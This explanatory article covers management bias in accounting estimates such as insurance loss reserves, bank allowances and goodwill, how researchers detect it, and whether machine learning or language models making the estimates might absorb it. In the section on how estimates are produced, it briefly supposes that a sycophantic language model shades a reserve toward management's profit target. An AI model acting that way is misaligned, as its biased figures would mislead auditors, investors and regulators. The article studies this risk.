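# Management bias in accounting estimates made by AI

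## Accounting estimates and the models that make them

Some figures in a company's accounts can be counted, such as the cash in its bank account, but others depend on future events and somebody has to judge them. An insurer must estimate what it will pay for accidents that have already occurred, a bank how much its borrowers won't repay, and a manufacturer what it will spend on warranty repairs. Accountants call these figures accounting estimates. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the rules that companies in much of the world follow, and its *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* defines accounting estimates as monetary amounts "subject to measurement uncertainty". A reserve, which banks call an allowance, is an amount that a company sets aside for expected costs such as insurance claims, warranty repairs or bad debts. An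 impairment is a write-down of an asset whose recoverable value has fallen below its value in the accounts.

Managers often have a preferred number, an estimate they want for reasons other than its accuracy, such as earning a bonus or meeting a profit forecast. Management bias is a lack of neutrality in an estimate, in favour of what managers want, whether or not anyone intended it. Earnings management is the use of accounting discretion to move reported profit towards a wanted figure. Levitt (1998), then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, called this practice a "widespread, but too little-challenged custom" in his speech *The "Numbers Game"*.

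Machine learning models and language models now do part of the estimating. A model has no bonus to earn, but its estimates could still be biased in the direction managers prefer because of what it learned in training, how people chose and adjusted it, or what it infers about its principal, the person or body it works for.

### Why more than one figure is defensible

Two competent actuaries with the same files can arrive at different reserves without either making a mistake. US actuaries who estimate an insurer's unpaid claims follow the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 43, Property/Casualty Unpaid Claim Estimates* (2007), which separates three sources of risk. Process risk arises because claims vary by chance even when everyone knows the odds. Parameter risk is the risk that the numbers used in a method don't represent the future. Model risk is the risk that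 the method doesn't suit the circumstances.

An actuary also has to choose what kind of figure to give, such as a mean, a median, a deliberately high or low estimate, or a specified percentile. The Actuarial Standards Board doesn't accept "best estimate" as a description, because the phrase describes the quality of the figure but not which of these measures it is meant to be. Below, an unbiased reserve is one that equals the expected cost of the claims.

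The IASB treats reasonable estimates as an essential part of accounts and holds that they don't undermine reliability. But a US tax dispute shows how much room a reasonable range leaves for choosing a figure. The insurer Acuity defended its reserve with reports from two independent consulting firms. According to *Lessons for Insurers from US Tax Court Acuity Decision*, each firm's actuary calculated a range of reasonable reserves and concluded that Acuity's figure was reasonable because it fell inside that range. The tax authority objected that "a range cannot be entered on a tax return". Acuity replied by quoting actuarial standards, which allow ranges.

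A company has to book one number, and the fact that the number lies inside the range is no evidence of why the company picked it. The tax authority was right about this, and the point matters well beyond tax.

### An insurer that needs $92 million

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 open claims. The cost of each follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve: most claims are modest and a few are very expensive. The median claim costs $8,000 and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.6. The expensive few pull the mean above the median:

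mean = 8,000 × exp(0.6² / 2) = 8,000 × 1.197 ≈ $9,578

Multiplying that by 10,000 gives an unbiased reserve of about $95.8 million. Management meets its profit target only if the reserve is $92 million or less. The gap is $3.8 million, or about 4%.

A reserve of $92 million is defensible because nobody knows the median and spread of the claims exactly. An actuary estimating them from 500 settled claims would face a standard error of about $2.8 million on the total. The reserve would then be only about 1.4 standard errors below the true figure, an error that an unbiased actuary could easily make by chance. Small changes in assumptions could also bring the reserve just under $92 million, such as using a log standard deviation of 0.528 instead of 0.6, or a median of $7,680 instead of $8,000. If the median and spread were known exactly and the claims were independent, $92 million would not be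 defensible. Chance alone would move the total by only about $0.6 million in a typical year, so the reserve would be about six standard deviations too low.

Bias in an estimate mostly changes when profit is reported. An insurer counts the money it adds to a reserve as an expense, so booking $92 million instead of $95.8 million raises this year's profit before tax by $3.8 million. If the claims then cost $95.8 million, later years' profits fall by $3.8 million. Avoiding an impairment has a similar effect. The company reports a higher profit this year and carries the asset at too high a value, which usually leads to higher depreciation, a larger write-down or a loss on sale later, though occasionally the asset recovers its value.

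The way a company accounts for a shortfall can make bias hard to detect. Under the IASB's rules, a company that revises an estimate because of new information or more experience puts the change through profit in the current period and, where relevant, in future ones. It doesn't restate the old accounts, because such a revision isn't the correction of an error. Restatement is for material errors, such as those that arise when a company ignored or misused reliable information it had at the time. The rules also forbid even small errors made on purpose to achieve a particular presentation. But the top-up to a reserve that was honestly estimated and fell short is the same entry in the books as the top-up to a shaded one. Accountants can calculate the hindsight error, the difference between the estimate and what the claims finally cost, only years later, and a single hindsight error can't separate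 bad luck from bias.

Management can also bias a reserve upwards. If the same insurer had a very good year and its profit target was already safe, booking $100 million would hide $4.2 million, which management could release into profit in a leaner year later. Levitt called these "cookie jar reserves" and described companies filling them by using unrealistic assumptions about loan losses, warranty costs and sales returns. He also described the "big bath", in which a company already reporting a bad year overstates its restructuring charges on the theory that investors will look past a one-time loss. The excess becomes income again when the estimates change. A reserve that stores profit for later misstates both the year it is booked and the year it is released, even though a high reserve looks prudent. The Actuarial Standards Board says actuaries should use assumptions with no known significant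 bias towards underestimation or overestimation.

### From the data to the booked figure

Someone first has to choose the data, including which settled claims to learn from, how many years to go back, and how to treat a few very large losses. Past claims may also be a poor guide if, for example, the claims department has started settling cases faster. The Actuarial Standards Board tells actuaries to consider such changes and to consider asking the principal for supporting information. It lets them rely on the principal's answers unless those seem unreasonable. Management therefore already has input at this stage, which is reasonable because it knows the business.

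When a machine learning model makes the estimate, its builders next choose a training target, which sets what the model should learn to predict and how to score its mistakes. The Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS) is a professional body for actuaries in property and casualty insurance. Its Machine Learning Working Party's *Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022) describes what these methods have in common. The builder fits a very flexible model to past cases by adjusting its parameters, typically until a measure of its errors (the loss function) is as small as possible. People choose which measure to use. DeepTriangle, a neural network which Kuo described in 2019, learned from the records of fifty insurers by minimising the average percentage error. A builder who minimised squared errors in dollars would get different reserves from the same records.

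Traditional reserving works from a triangle, a table that shows how much the insurer had paid on each year's accidents after one year, after two years and so on. The actuary uses the older, nearly complete years to project the younger ones. Machine learning models can instead work claim by claim and use details that a triangle leaves out, such as the injured body part or the text of the claim description. They don't always outperform the traditional method. The CAS Machine Learning Working Party reports that one set of neural networks did so in three of the four lines of business tested. The Actuarial Standards Board wants actuaries to consider several methods and to explain themselves if they use only one for any material part of the estimate, so a typical reserving exercise produces several candidate figures.

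The actuary next makes assumptions about how fast repair costs will rise, whether courts will award more, and how long claims will stay open. A principal who disagrees with these assumptions can ask to see the result under a different set, and the actuary may provide it with suitable disclosure. The request is proper, but it lets management find out which assumptions lead to $92 million.

Management may then add an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output before the company reports it. There can be good reasons for one, such as a new law that took effect after the model's data was collected. The Actuarial Standards Board uses the word "reserve" only for the amount the company books, and its standard doesn't cover what the principal does with the actuary's estimate. An actuary can therefore estimate $95.8 million and the company can book $92 million without the actuary breaching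 that standard. The last step is a written justification to the board and the auditors of why the figure is reasonable, which a capable writer could produce for any number in the range.

A statistical model trained on claims turns a fixed set of inputs into a number. A bank's loan model typically multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults by the amount owed and by the share of it that the bank would lose. Neither model uses the profit target unless somebody builds it in, so a preferred number has to come in through people's choices or the data. A language model, by contrast, reads whatever documents it receives (claim files, emails, perhaps the budget), proposes a figure and writes the reasons for it. Those documents may include the profit target. Language models are also prone to sycophancy, a tendency to give the answer the user or principal seems to want. An analysis agent, a language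 model that writes and runs its own code to analyse data and report a result, can also build the statistical model, and so could make nearly all the choices above by itself.

### What companies use, and how good it is

Insurers use AI widely, but mostly for work other than reserving. Written evidence to the UK Parliament cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 95% of insurance firms reported using AI in some form. The consultancy WTW surveyed 59 property and casualty insurers in the United States and Canada, and close to 80% relied on advanced rating and pricing models, according to Insurance Business' *Analytics investment pays off for P&C insurers*. Only 20% used analytics for case reserving, which is setting the amount for an individual known claim, Carrier Management (2026) reports from the same survey. The Machine Learning in Reserving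 Working Party's *2020 Surveys of the use of ML in reserving* found that four of nine Canadian insurers used machine learning in the reserving process, and one of those four used it to book reserves. The samples are small and the questions differ, so these figures don't establish a trend.

Language models have spread faster, again mostly outside reserving. More than half of the insurers in the WTW survey used them or other generative AI, and another 29% planned to within two years. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that 64% of the use cases were internal, including document analysis, data extraction, coding and decision support. Insurance Journal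 (2026) describes live use as most evident in IT, administration, underwriting and claims. The LMA (2026), which represents underwriting firms at Lloyd's of London, saw significant progress in the firms' AI governance over the past year, while their uses of AI were still developing.

The professional bodies are cautious about using language models in reserving. The American Academy of Actuaries' *AI Use Cases in Insurance and Pension* (2026) describes AI summarising information and spotting trends across similar lines and regions, as one of many sources for the actuary's decision. It also describes language models drafting the documentation of actuarial models for different audiences, a task close to drafting the written justification. In a bulletin from the Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026), the actuary Shane Leib lists setting assumptions among the tasks where AI should serve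 only as a cross-check. Companies may not follow this advice.

The insurers' surveys don't cover banks' allowances or the impairments and warranty reserves of ordinary companies, so their percentages can't be assumed to apply to those estimates. For accounting in general, Stratopoulos and Wang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Accounting Research*, write that practitioners are integrating AI into their work and becoming more productive. That finding is too broad to show how often a language model proposes the figure that ends up in a company's accounts.

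Current models do some accounting tasks much better than others. Finding a stated figure in a long document is close to solved. In a test published by the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, Simon Hatzesberger and Iris Nonneman had five language models perform a total of 900 extractions from the 2025 annual reports of AXA, Generali and Zurich. Every model got every solvency ratio and discount rate right. On financial strength ratings, where a model has to tell a holding company from its subsidiaries, scores ranged from 66.7% to 100%. Stratopoulos and Wang cite earlier work in which language models passed the professional exams for public and management accountants.

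AI models do much worse on whole jobs. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies at the end of the month, when accountants close the books. More than 40 accounting professionals wrote the tasks and the marking criteria. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on a typical attempt. For 58% of the tasks, no model ever produced a full solution. When each model tried every task eight times, the most consistent one got only 2.6% of them right on all eight attempts. About seven in ten of the top three models' failures were errors of reasoning. For example, a model might spot a discrepancy early on and then leave it out of its final journal entry. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what AI can do by the end of 2026.

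Incompetence and bias are different faults. A model that errs at random will estimate too high about as often as too low, so a company can't count on it for the number it wants. But if the model gives a different answer each time, a person who dislikes the first answer can run it again. As Leib puts it, "A reserve can be wrong without looking absurd," so a bad figure won't necessarily stand out.

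The case of the insurer with 10,000 open claims raises two questions. The first is whether management's wish for a reserve of $92 million or less, which has no bearing on what the claims will cost, can change the estimate when a model makes it. The second is whether anyone would notice that influence if the reserve came out at $92 million, supported by plausible assumptions and a well-written memo.

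## How managers bias estimates and how the bias is detected

For decades, accounting researchers have looked for management bias in estimates made by people, and some of their clearest evidence comes from American property and casualty insurers. These companies must publish revisions of their old reserves, so outsiders can eventually compare what an insurer reserved with what the claims cost. Most other companies disclose much less about how their estimates turned out, so researchers have to infer bias from profits, cash flows and the digits of reported earnings.

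### What managers want from an estimate

Managers may want a particular profit because their pay depends on it, because it affects the share price, or because a regulator or tax authority will react to it (Jaspersen, Richter and Zoller, 2020, *Predicting Earnings Management from Qualitative Disclosures*). Some of these motives can favour a lower profit. Suppose a bonus plan pays nothing below a profit threshold and nothing extra above a cap. A manager just short of the threshold gains by lowering a reserve, while one already above the cap gains by raising it and saving the excess profit for next year. A textbook chapter, *Earnings management*, credits Healy (1985) with the point that bonus plans can push profit either way. A test based on the assumption that every manager with a bonus plan inflates profit will average the two biases together and may detect neither.

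Solvency rules give weak insurers a reason to set reserves too low. *Optimistic Reporting in the Property-Casualty Insurance Industry* (Petroni, 1992) found that financially weak insurers underestimated their reserves relative to other insurers, after controlling for outside economic factors. Insurers close to attracting regulators' attention understated them even more. US regulators screen insurers with financial ratios called IRIS ratios, and usually intervene when an insurer fails four. According to *Do insurers manipulate loss reserves to mask solvency problems?*, almost two-thirds of the insurers that would have failed four or more ratios adjusted their reserves enough to report fewer than four failures. Some of them may have done so by honest error, since any reserve that is too low improves the reported ratios. Credit ratings create a similar motive. *Three Essays on Insurer Loss Reserve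 Errors* (Eastman, 2017) found that insurers rated below their target used reserves to raise profit, but found no such evidence for insurers at or above their target.

Tax gives insurers the opposite incentive, to set reserves high. An insurer can deduct additions to its reserves from taxable income, so a high reserve postpones tax, which is why the US tax authority challenged Acuity's reserves. In January 2012 a new US accounting rule on income taxes weakened this incentive for private insurers, while public insurers already faced a similar rule. *The Effect of SSAP 101* reports that private insurers then reduced their loss provisions significantly relative to public ones, and that the effect was stronger where the tax authority monitored an insurer more closely. This is good evidence that the tax incentive influenced the estimates, because a rule about accounting for tax doesn't change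 what claims will cost.

Managers also use reserves to avoid reporting a loss and to smooth profit from year to year. Beaver, McNichols and Nelson (2003), in *Management of the loss reserve accrual and the distribution of earnings*, found that insurers with small profits understated their reserves relative to insurers with small losses. Reserves raised profit most at companies with small profits and lowered it most at companies with the highest earnings. Public companies and mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders) managed reserves to avoid reporting losses, but private companies did not.

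Honest mistakes could explain part of this pattern, but not all of it. An insurer that accidentally sets its reserve too low reports a higher profit, so insurers that make this mistake will report earnings just above zero more often than just below it. But if mistakes were the whole explanation, the companies with the highest earnings would tend to have the most understated reserves, and Beaver and colleagues found the opposite.

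### Comparing the reserve with the cost of the claims

The hindsight error is the most direct measure of bias. Jaspersen and colleagues give the usual formula:

error = losses as estimated in year t − the same losses as re-estimated in year t + n

Researchers usually set n to five years and divide the error by the insurer's total assets to compare large and small companies. A positive error means that the insurer reserved too much. If the insurer with 10,000 open claims books $92 million and the claims turn out to cost $95.8 million, its error is −$3.8 million.

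Errors of this size are common. Jaspersen and colleagues collected the 2012 accounts of 722 US insurers, whose reserves averaged $734 million. Five years later, the average revised figure was $702 million, so the original reserves were about 4.5% too high in total. Of the insurers, 68.6% had reserved too much. The 4% gap in the example is in the other direction, but its size would not attract attention.

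Bias is easier to detect from several years of errors than from one. Suppose the insurer biases its reserve by $3.8 million in the same direction every year, while honest estimation error has a standard deviation of about $2.9 million. If the honest errors were independent, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to the average of four years' errors, would detect the bias about 84% of the time. The result would come five years after the fourth reserve. If management instead biased reserves down in bad years and up in good ones, the average error could be close to zero and the test would miss the bias.

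Different insurers' honest errors aren't independent, however. *Ignorance of Crowds* (2022) describes how, in several major lines of commercial insurance, the whole industry's first estimates for accidents in 1997 to 2001 fell well short of the final cost. A researcher looking at one insurer's errors from those years could easily mistake a shared misjudgement for bias. The usual remedy is to compare insurers that have a motive to bias their estimates with insurers that don't, in the same year. This removes the shared error, but it doesn't help if the motive is correlated with honest error. For example, a financially weak insurer may be weak because it covers risks that are hard to estimate.

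Researchers also look for bias by testing whether revisions are predictable. If a reserve used all the available information, this year's revision would not help predict next year's. Beaver and McNichols (1998), in *The Characteristics and Valuation of Loss Reserves of Property Casualty Insurers*, found that revisions were substantially correlated from one year to the next, which they read as consistent with managers exercising discretion. But actuaries who are slow to respond to news would produce the same correlation.

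### The Jones regressions

Where no one publishes revisions, researchers usually start from accruals, the part of profit that didn't arrive as cash during the year:

total accruals = profit − operating cash flow

Lowering a reserve by $3.8 million raises accruals by $3.8 million, because profit goes up and cash doesn't change. But most accruals are innocent. A growing company sells more on credit, and a company with many machines records a lot of depreciation. Jones (1991) therefore used a regression to predict how large a company's accruals would normally be:

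TA = α₁(1/A) + α₂ΔREV + α₃PPE + ε

A is total assets at the start of the year, TA is total accruals, ΔREV is the change in revenue, and PPE is the cost of property, plant and equipment. TA, ΔREV and PPE are each divided by A. The modified Jones model replaces ΔREV with ΔREV − ΔREC, where ΔREC is the change in what customers owe, because managers can inflate revenue by booking doubtful credit sales, and the original model would treat the resulting accruals as normal growth.

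The researcher estimates the coefficients from other companies in the same industry and year, or from the same company's earlier years, and subtracts the predicted accruals from the actual ones. The residual, ε, is the estimate of "discretionary accruals". For example, a company with assets of $1 billion might have predicted accruals of −$60 million, mostly because of depreciation. If its actual accruals are −$30 million, the residual is +$30 million, or 3% of assets. Managers may have added that $30 million, but the residual also includes everything else the regression failed to predict.

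The modified Jones model leaves large residuals. In *Estimating discretionary accruals in the cross-section of firms*, Fiechter and Wallmeier (2026) applied the model to 149,219 company-years (one company's accounts for one year) from the United States between 1987 and 2022, excluding financial companies. The standard deviation of the residuals was 9.3% of assets. They then took random samples of these real accounts, added a known amount of fake profit to every company in the sample, and checked how often a test at the 5% significance level detected it.

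| Company-years in the sample | False alarms, nothing added | Detected, 1% of assets added | Detected, 2% added | Detected, 3% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1% | 7.7% | 15.8% | 26.4% |
| 25 | 6.7% | 11.4% | 24.7% | 40.5% |
| 50 | 4.6% | 12.7% | 35.4% | 61.0% |
| 100 | 5.7% | 19.4% | 60.0% | 87.8% |

In the bottom row, averaging 100 residuals reduces the standard error to about 0.93% of assets, so manipulation equal to 1% of assets is only about one standard error from zero.

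These results are for random samples, but the companies that researchers suspect of manipulation are rarely a random sample. When Fiechter and Wallmeier drew 100 company-years from those with above-median profits and added no manipulation, the modified Jones test gave a false alarm 90.8% of the time. The model in effect treats cash flow plus predicted accruals as the best guess of a company's true profit. It does not account for true profitability usually falling within a fairly narrow range, so very high reported profits tend to come with positive residuals even when nobody has cheated. A version that adjusts for profitability reduced the false alarm rate to 6.7%. But when they selected companies by estimated true profitability instead, the adjusted version gave a false alarm 99.9% of the time. A researcher therefore has to know how the suspected companies differ from others before choosing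 a test. Fiechter and Wallmeier offer a diagnostic for this, though they concede that the settings can be hard to tell apart.

Growth causes similar trouble because fast-growing companies legitimately need more stock and extend more credit. Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh show in *The effects of firm growth* that models without adequate controls for growth produce many false alarms, particularly in quarterly data. *Accounting for uncertainty* (2021) proposes averaging over several models of normal accruals instead of relying on one.

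The test is close to useless for a single company. The textbook chapter replicates an evaluation by Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney (1995), fitting the models to each of 1,000 companies' own histories and testing one randomly chosen year. When no manipulation was added to the data, a test for inflated profit at the 5% significance level flagged 10.3% of the companies under the Jones model and 10.6% under the modified one. When the added manipulation was worth less than 10% of assets, the tests generally caught it well under half the time. Real manipulation can be far smaller. The eye-care company Bausch & Lomb overstated its 1993 profit by at least $17.6 million, or 11%, partly by pushing contact lenses onto distributors just before the year ended. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took action over the overstatement, which was only about 0.7% of the company's assets.

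Fiechter and Wallmeier found a similar pattern in 904 company-years in which the SEC alleged that profits were overstated. The average residual was 1.3% of assets, which is clearly different from zero across so many cases but small next to the ordinary spread of 9.3%. These companies may not be typical. Dechow and colleagues (2011) caution that the SEC may prefer cases where the share price fell sharply once the manipulation came out, because investors' identifiable losses are greater.

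Whether such error rates are acceptable depends on who is using the test. *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance* argues that accounting researchers worry far more about false alarms than about missed cases, which limits the practical use of their work. An auditor deciding which files to open first can tolerate far more false alarms than a regulator preparing an accusation.

### Loan losses, goodwill and other single estimates

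A researcher can avoid some of this noise by studying one accrual instead of all of them. The procedure is similar. The researcher predicts the estimate from the facts that should drive it, then checks whether the residual is larger where managers have a motive to bias the estimate. McNichols and Wilson (1988) did this for bad debts. The prediction can use details specific to that estimate, but the test will miss any bias elsewhere.

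Studies of bias at banks usually examine the loan-loss provision, the amount a bank adds to its allowance in a year. A simple model predicts it from the change in nonperforming loans, which are loans on which borrowers have fallen seriously behind. Basu, Vitanza and Wang show why this relationship is not a straight line. When a bank writes off a bad loan, its nonperforming loans fall, but it may have to make a new provision to refill the allowance, so provisions can stay high while nonperforming loans go down. In their simulations, models that ignored write-offs and this asymmetry found managed increases in provisions too often among banks with extreme changes in nonperforming loans, and managed decreases too often among banks with moderate changes. Some evidence of bias in loan-loss provisions could therefore be an artefact of the model. A difference in provisions between banks with and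 without a motive to bias them is convincing evidence only if their loans behaved similarly.

Bias is even harder to detect in goodwill, the amount a buyer paid for a business above the value of its identifiable assets. Suppose a business carried at $150 million should produce $10 million of cash next year, growing by 2% a year. At a discount rate of 9%, it is worth 10 / (0.09 − 0.02) = $143 million, and the company must record an impairment of $7 million. At 8.5%, it is worth $154 million and there is no impairment. The discount rate can't later be checked against a settled claim, so goodwill has no equivalent of the insurer's hindsight error. Ramanna and Watts (2012) studied US companies whose share prices suggested that their goodwill had lost value. The study found some evidence that managers' incentives helped explain which companies avoided a write-down, and no evidence that these managers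 had favourable private information.

### Waiting for the reversal

Biased accruals eventually reverse. *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) gives the example of a company that normally has revenue of $100, expenses of $60 and a profit of $40. One year revenue drops to $90, so the true profit is $30. Managers underestimate bad debts by $10 and report $40. The next year revenue returns to $100, but the bad debts left out the year before raise expenses to $70 and reduce profit to $30.

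The managers could have cut advertising by $10 instead. This is "real" earnings management, which changes the business rather than an estimate. The cut would have lost the company $15 of sales the following year, and profit would have fallen to $25. The effect of a real cut shows up mainly in later cash flows, whereas bias in an estimate reverses through later accruals.

*Detecting Earnings Management* (Dechow, Hutton and colleagues, 2012) tests for unusually high accruals in the suspect year followed by unusually low ones when the reversal is due. Including the reversal increased the power of the test by around 40%. The researcher has to know roughly when the reversal will come. This is feasible for bad debts, which usually become clear within a year or so, but much harder for liability claims that stay open for a decade. Honest errors also reverse, so a reversal doesn't show that the original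 error was deliberate.

### Gaps just below a target and missing digits

If managers turn small losses into small profits, too few companies should report earnings just below zero and too many just above it. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) tested this by sorting US companies into narrow bands of profit relative to company size. The expected number in a band is roughly the average of its two neighbours. If the neighbours contain 60 and 140 companies, the band between them should contain about 100, and a count of 70 would be about two and a half standard errors too low. Burgstahler and Dichev found a clear shortage of small losses and an excess of small profits, and estimated that 30% to 44% of companies facing a small loss had managed their earnings to report a profit.

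The method can be used as soon as companies publish their accounts, but it only describes a group, so it has no error rate for any individual company. It also doesn't show how a company reached the threshold. Gerakos and colleagues note that no strong evidence links the gap to discretionary accruals, even though researchers often treat the gap as obvious proof of earnings management. For insurers, the difference in reserves that Beaver and colleagues found on either side of zero is some evidence of that link.

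The digits of earnings per share can reveal even smaller adjustments. A company with 100 million shares and a profit of $12.4 million earns 12.4 cents a share, which it reports as 12. Ignoring tax, another $100,000 would bring it to 12.5 cents, which it can report as 13. The insurer in the example could find $100,000 by lowering its reserve by about 0.1%. If enough companies do this, the first decimal place of earnings per share in cents will be a 4 less often than the one time in ten expected by chance. Grundfest and Malenko documented this shortage of 4s in the quarterly earnings of US companies and named it "quadrophobia".

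The test needs a long record to assess a single company. An honest company has about a 12% chance of having no 4s in 20 quarters and about a 1.5% chance of having none in 40. But among 5,000 honest companies, about 74 would still have no 4s in ten years. The missing 4s also don't show which estimate was changed, or whether the company delayed an expense instead. Other digit tests compare the leading digits of many figures with Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many kinds of data begin with 1. These tests are better suited to finding large sets of invented figures than one slightly altered reserve, because changing $95.8 million to $92 million doesn't change the leading digit.

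### Machine learning detectors

Jaspersen and colleagues tried to predict the direction of an insurer's reserve error without waiting five years. They used the section of the annual report in which managers discuss results, on the theory that managers who adjust the numbers can't remove every trace of this from the text. Their program converted each report into weights for single words and two-word phrases, giving the most weight to terms that were frequent in that report but rare in others. They compared twelve kinds of model, added information on profit, growth and solvency, then trained the final classifier on 577 of the 722 insurers and tested it on the other 145.

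The classifier correctly predicted whether reserves were too high or too low for 68% to 70% of the test insurers. But 68.6% of all the insurers had over-reserved, so always answering "too high" would have been about as accurate. At best, the classifier got about two more companies right out of 145. On a fairer measure, it ranked a randomly chosen over-reserver above a randomly chosen under-reserver 62% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The text therefore seems to contain some information about the direction of the error, but too little to support an accusation against any company.

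It is also unclear what the classifier learned to recognise. It was trained to predict whether the reserve turned out too high or too low, and honest errors can cause either. Certain words may just identify insurers in lines of business where claims came in below expectations after 2012. Jaspersen and colleagues used a single year of accounts, so their results can't rule this out.

### How common is earnings management?

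Because the tests are weak, researchers have long disagreed about how much earnings management there is. Gerakos and colleagues recount the sceptics' case. Ball (2013) called the belief that earnings management is "rife" one of the "most incorrect" in the accounting literature. Ball argued that the amounts implied by the research were implausibly large, and found it odd that academics could detect distortions that auditors apparently could not, even though auditors had far better information and every reason to look. Lewellen and Resutek (2019) and Rountree, Sivaramakrishnan and Wang (2024) worked out how much manipulation the published patterns would require and concluded that deliberate distortion couldn't plausibly explain them.

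Gerakos and colleagues used their own data and reached a different conclusion. They studied company-years with a small rise in profit, treating the 3,268 without sales growth as suspicious and the 19,597 with sales growth as controls. An extra dollar of profit predicted about 14 cents less profit the following year in the suspicious group than in the control group, as expected if some suspicious companies had shifted profit from later years into the current one. The difference appeared in both cash flows and accruals. The researchers also argue that sceptics who estimate one kind of earnings management at a time may underestimate the total, because companies can use both kinds together.

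Their quarterly results bear more directly on estimates. They compared suspect companies, which met analysts' fourth-quarter forecasts or beat them by one cent a share, with companies that missed by one or two cents. Profits were again less persistent at the suspect companies, by about 9 cents in the dollar, but this time the difference came through accruals rather than cash. That makes sense, because with a few weeks left in the year managers can change an estimate much more easily than they can change how the business operates.

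This doesn't fully answer Ball's objection. Companies without sales growth differ from growing ones in ways unrelated to accounting, which alone could make their profits less persistent. The quarterly comparison is tighter, but the model that fits it best requires adjustments as large as those Ball found hard to believe. Their standard deviation is 1.2% of assets in a single quarter, while the median company in Fiechter and Wallmeier's broader sample earned 2.9% of its assets in a whole year.

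The insurance evidence is harder to dismiss. Researchers can see a pattern that auditors missed because they know what the claims eventually cost, which no auditor could know when signing the accounts. The direction of the bias also changes with the motive, which luck doesn't explain well. Weak insurers reserve too little, the most profitable ones reserve too much, and private insurers cut their provisions when a new rule made over-reserving less useful for tax. The studies show a tendency across groups of companies, but they can't measure what share of reserves managers deliberately bias.

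## Bias from the data and the target a model is trained on

A statistical model could estimate reserves in place of managers, whose motives may bias the figures they book. In tests on the real accounts of American insurers, models did better than managers in most comparisons. But a model can still learn managers' bias from its training data, or become biased through the way people clean the data and score its errors.

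### Models against managers

*Machine learning improves accounting estimates* (Ding, Lev and colleagues, 2020) used 32,939 observations from the annual filings of US property and casualty insurers from 1996 to 2017. Each observation covered one company's business in one line of insurance for one year. The models predicted what the insurer would pay over ten years for that year's accidents, so the training target was money paid rather than anyone's estimate. The inputs included claims outstanding, premiums, payments so far, the company's size and local economic growth.

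Ding and colleagues compared four algorithms. Linear regression adds up weighted inputs, and a neural network passes them through several layers of weighted connections. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, while a gradient boosting machine adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The random forest did well in four lines of insurance and linear regression in the fifth. The researchers then tested these models on later years. For example, a model built on accidents up to 2005 predicted the cost of accidents in 2006, and so on up to 2008. They ran each test with and without managers' first estimate among the inputs.

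The table gives the reduction in average absolute error compared with managers. A negative figure means that managers were more accurate.

| Line of insurance | Without managers' estimates: 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | With managers' estimates: 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private car liability | 10% | 11% | 20% | 13% | 19% | 18% |
| Commercial car liability | 4% | 7% | 24% | 10% | 11% | 23% |
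| Workers' compensation | 59% | 58% | 27% | 63% | 60% | 29% |
| Commercial multi-peril | 26% | 16% | −26% | 36% | 20% | −12% |
| Homeowners and farmowners | −76% | −48% | −43% | −15% | −15% | −1% |

The insurer Sentry Select estimated that its 2007 private car accidents would cost $43.7 million. The model that didn't use this estimate predicted $41.0 million, and the actual cost was $39.8 million. Managers did better than the model on homeowners' insurance, probably because insurers pay about 73% of those losses in the year of the accident, so managers already know most of the cost when they make their estimate. The public filings also mix catastrophes with ordinary claims, which managers can tell apart and the model couldn't.

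The gain was smaller overall than in workers' compensation. Managers' average absolute error was 1.20% of the insurer's assets, compared with 1.10% for the models without managers' estimates and 1.06% for the models with them.

The models also learned from outcomes that managers could not yet have known, although the models' inputs were available at the time. The model that predicted 2006 had learned from ten years of payments on 2005 accidents, which were complete only in 2014. At the end of 2006, an insurer had full ten-year records only for accidents in 1997 or earlier. Managers could have projected much of the rest, since in every line insurers had paid at least 93% of the cost by the fifth year after the accident year. Even so, some of the models' advantage over managers probably came from hindsight.

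### Why the managers did worse

A manager can be less accurate than a model without being biased. *Machine learning improves accounting* (Bertomeu, 2020), a discussion of the insurance study, distinguishes three explanations: the manager may overlook information, use a poor statistical model, or want something other than accuracy. Bertomeu considers it unlikely that managers overlooked information, because adding their estimates to the inputs barely changed which other variables mattered most. There was some sign that they used a poor statistical model. For certain mid-sized estimates, the amount already paid helped predict the final cost, which suggests that managers had not made full use of it.

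Ding and colleagues also found evidence for the third explanation. They found the same effects of tax, small profits and weak solvency in managers' errors as earlier studies had. When they repeated the test on the errors of the models without managers' estimates, they found no significant effect in the directions that these motives predict.

The models' errors may still have been related to the motives. Their association with the tax measure was more than two standard errors from zero, but in the opposite direction to the one tested, so the one-sided test didn't count it. This association may be an artefact, because an appendix to the paper defines the tax measure as including the true reserve. An unexpectedly expensive year would therefore raise the measure and also leave the model's estimate too low.

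A second study on real accounts, *Warranty Provisions* (Becker and Schölzel, 2025), found more innocent causes. It used internal data from a large European manufacturer. The study's models were consistently more accurate than the company's experts on individual warranty obligations. The gap widened when obligations were added up across similar products, because the models overstated costs less often and less severely. Becker and Schölzel traced the larger human errors mainly to the company's estimation method, which used overly broad groups and stayed too close to historical costs. Their interviews suggested that the company kept this method because people were slow to learn from its errors, auditors preferred the process to stay the same, and there were "strategic considerations". An honest mistake in a method may therefore last longer if the result suits management.

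Bertomeu proposes comparing a manager's estimate with a model's and measuring management bias as the part of the gap that motives can explain. This works only if the same motives haven't affected the model.

### Learning from managers' own figures

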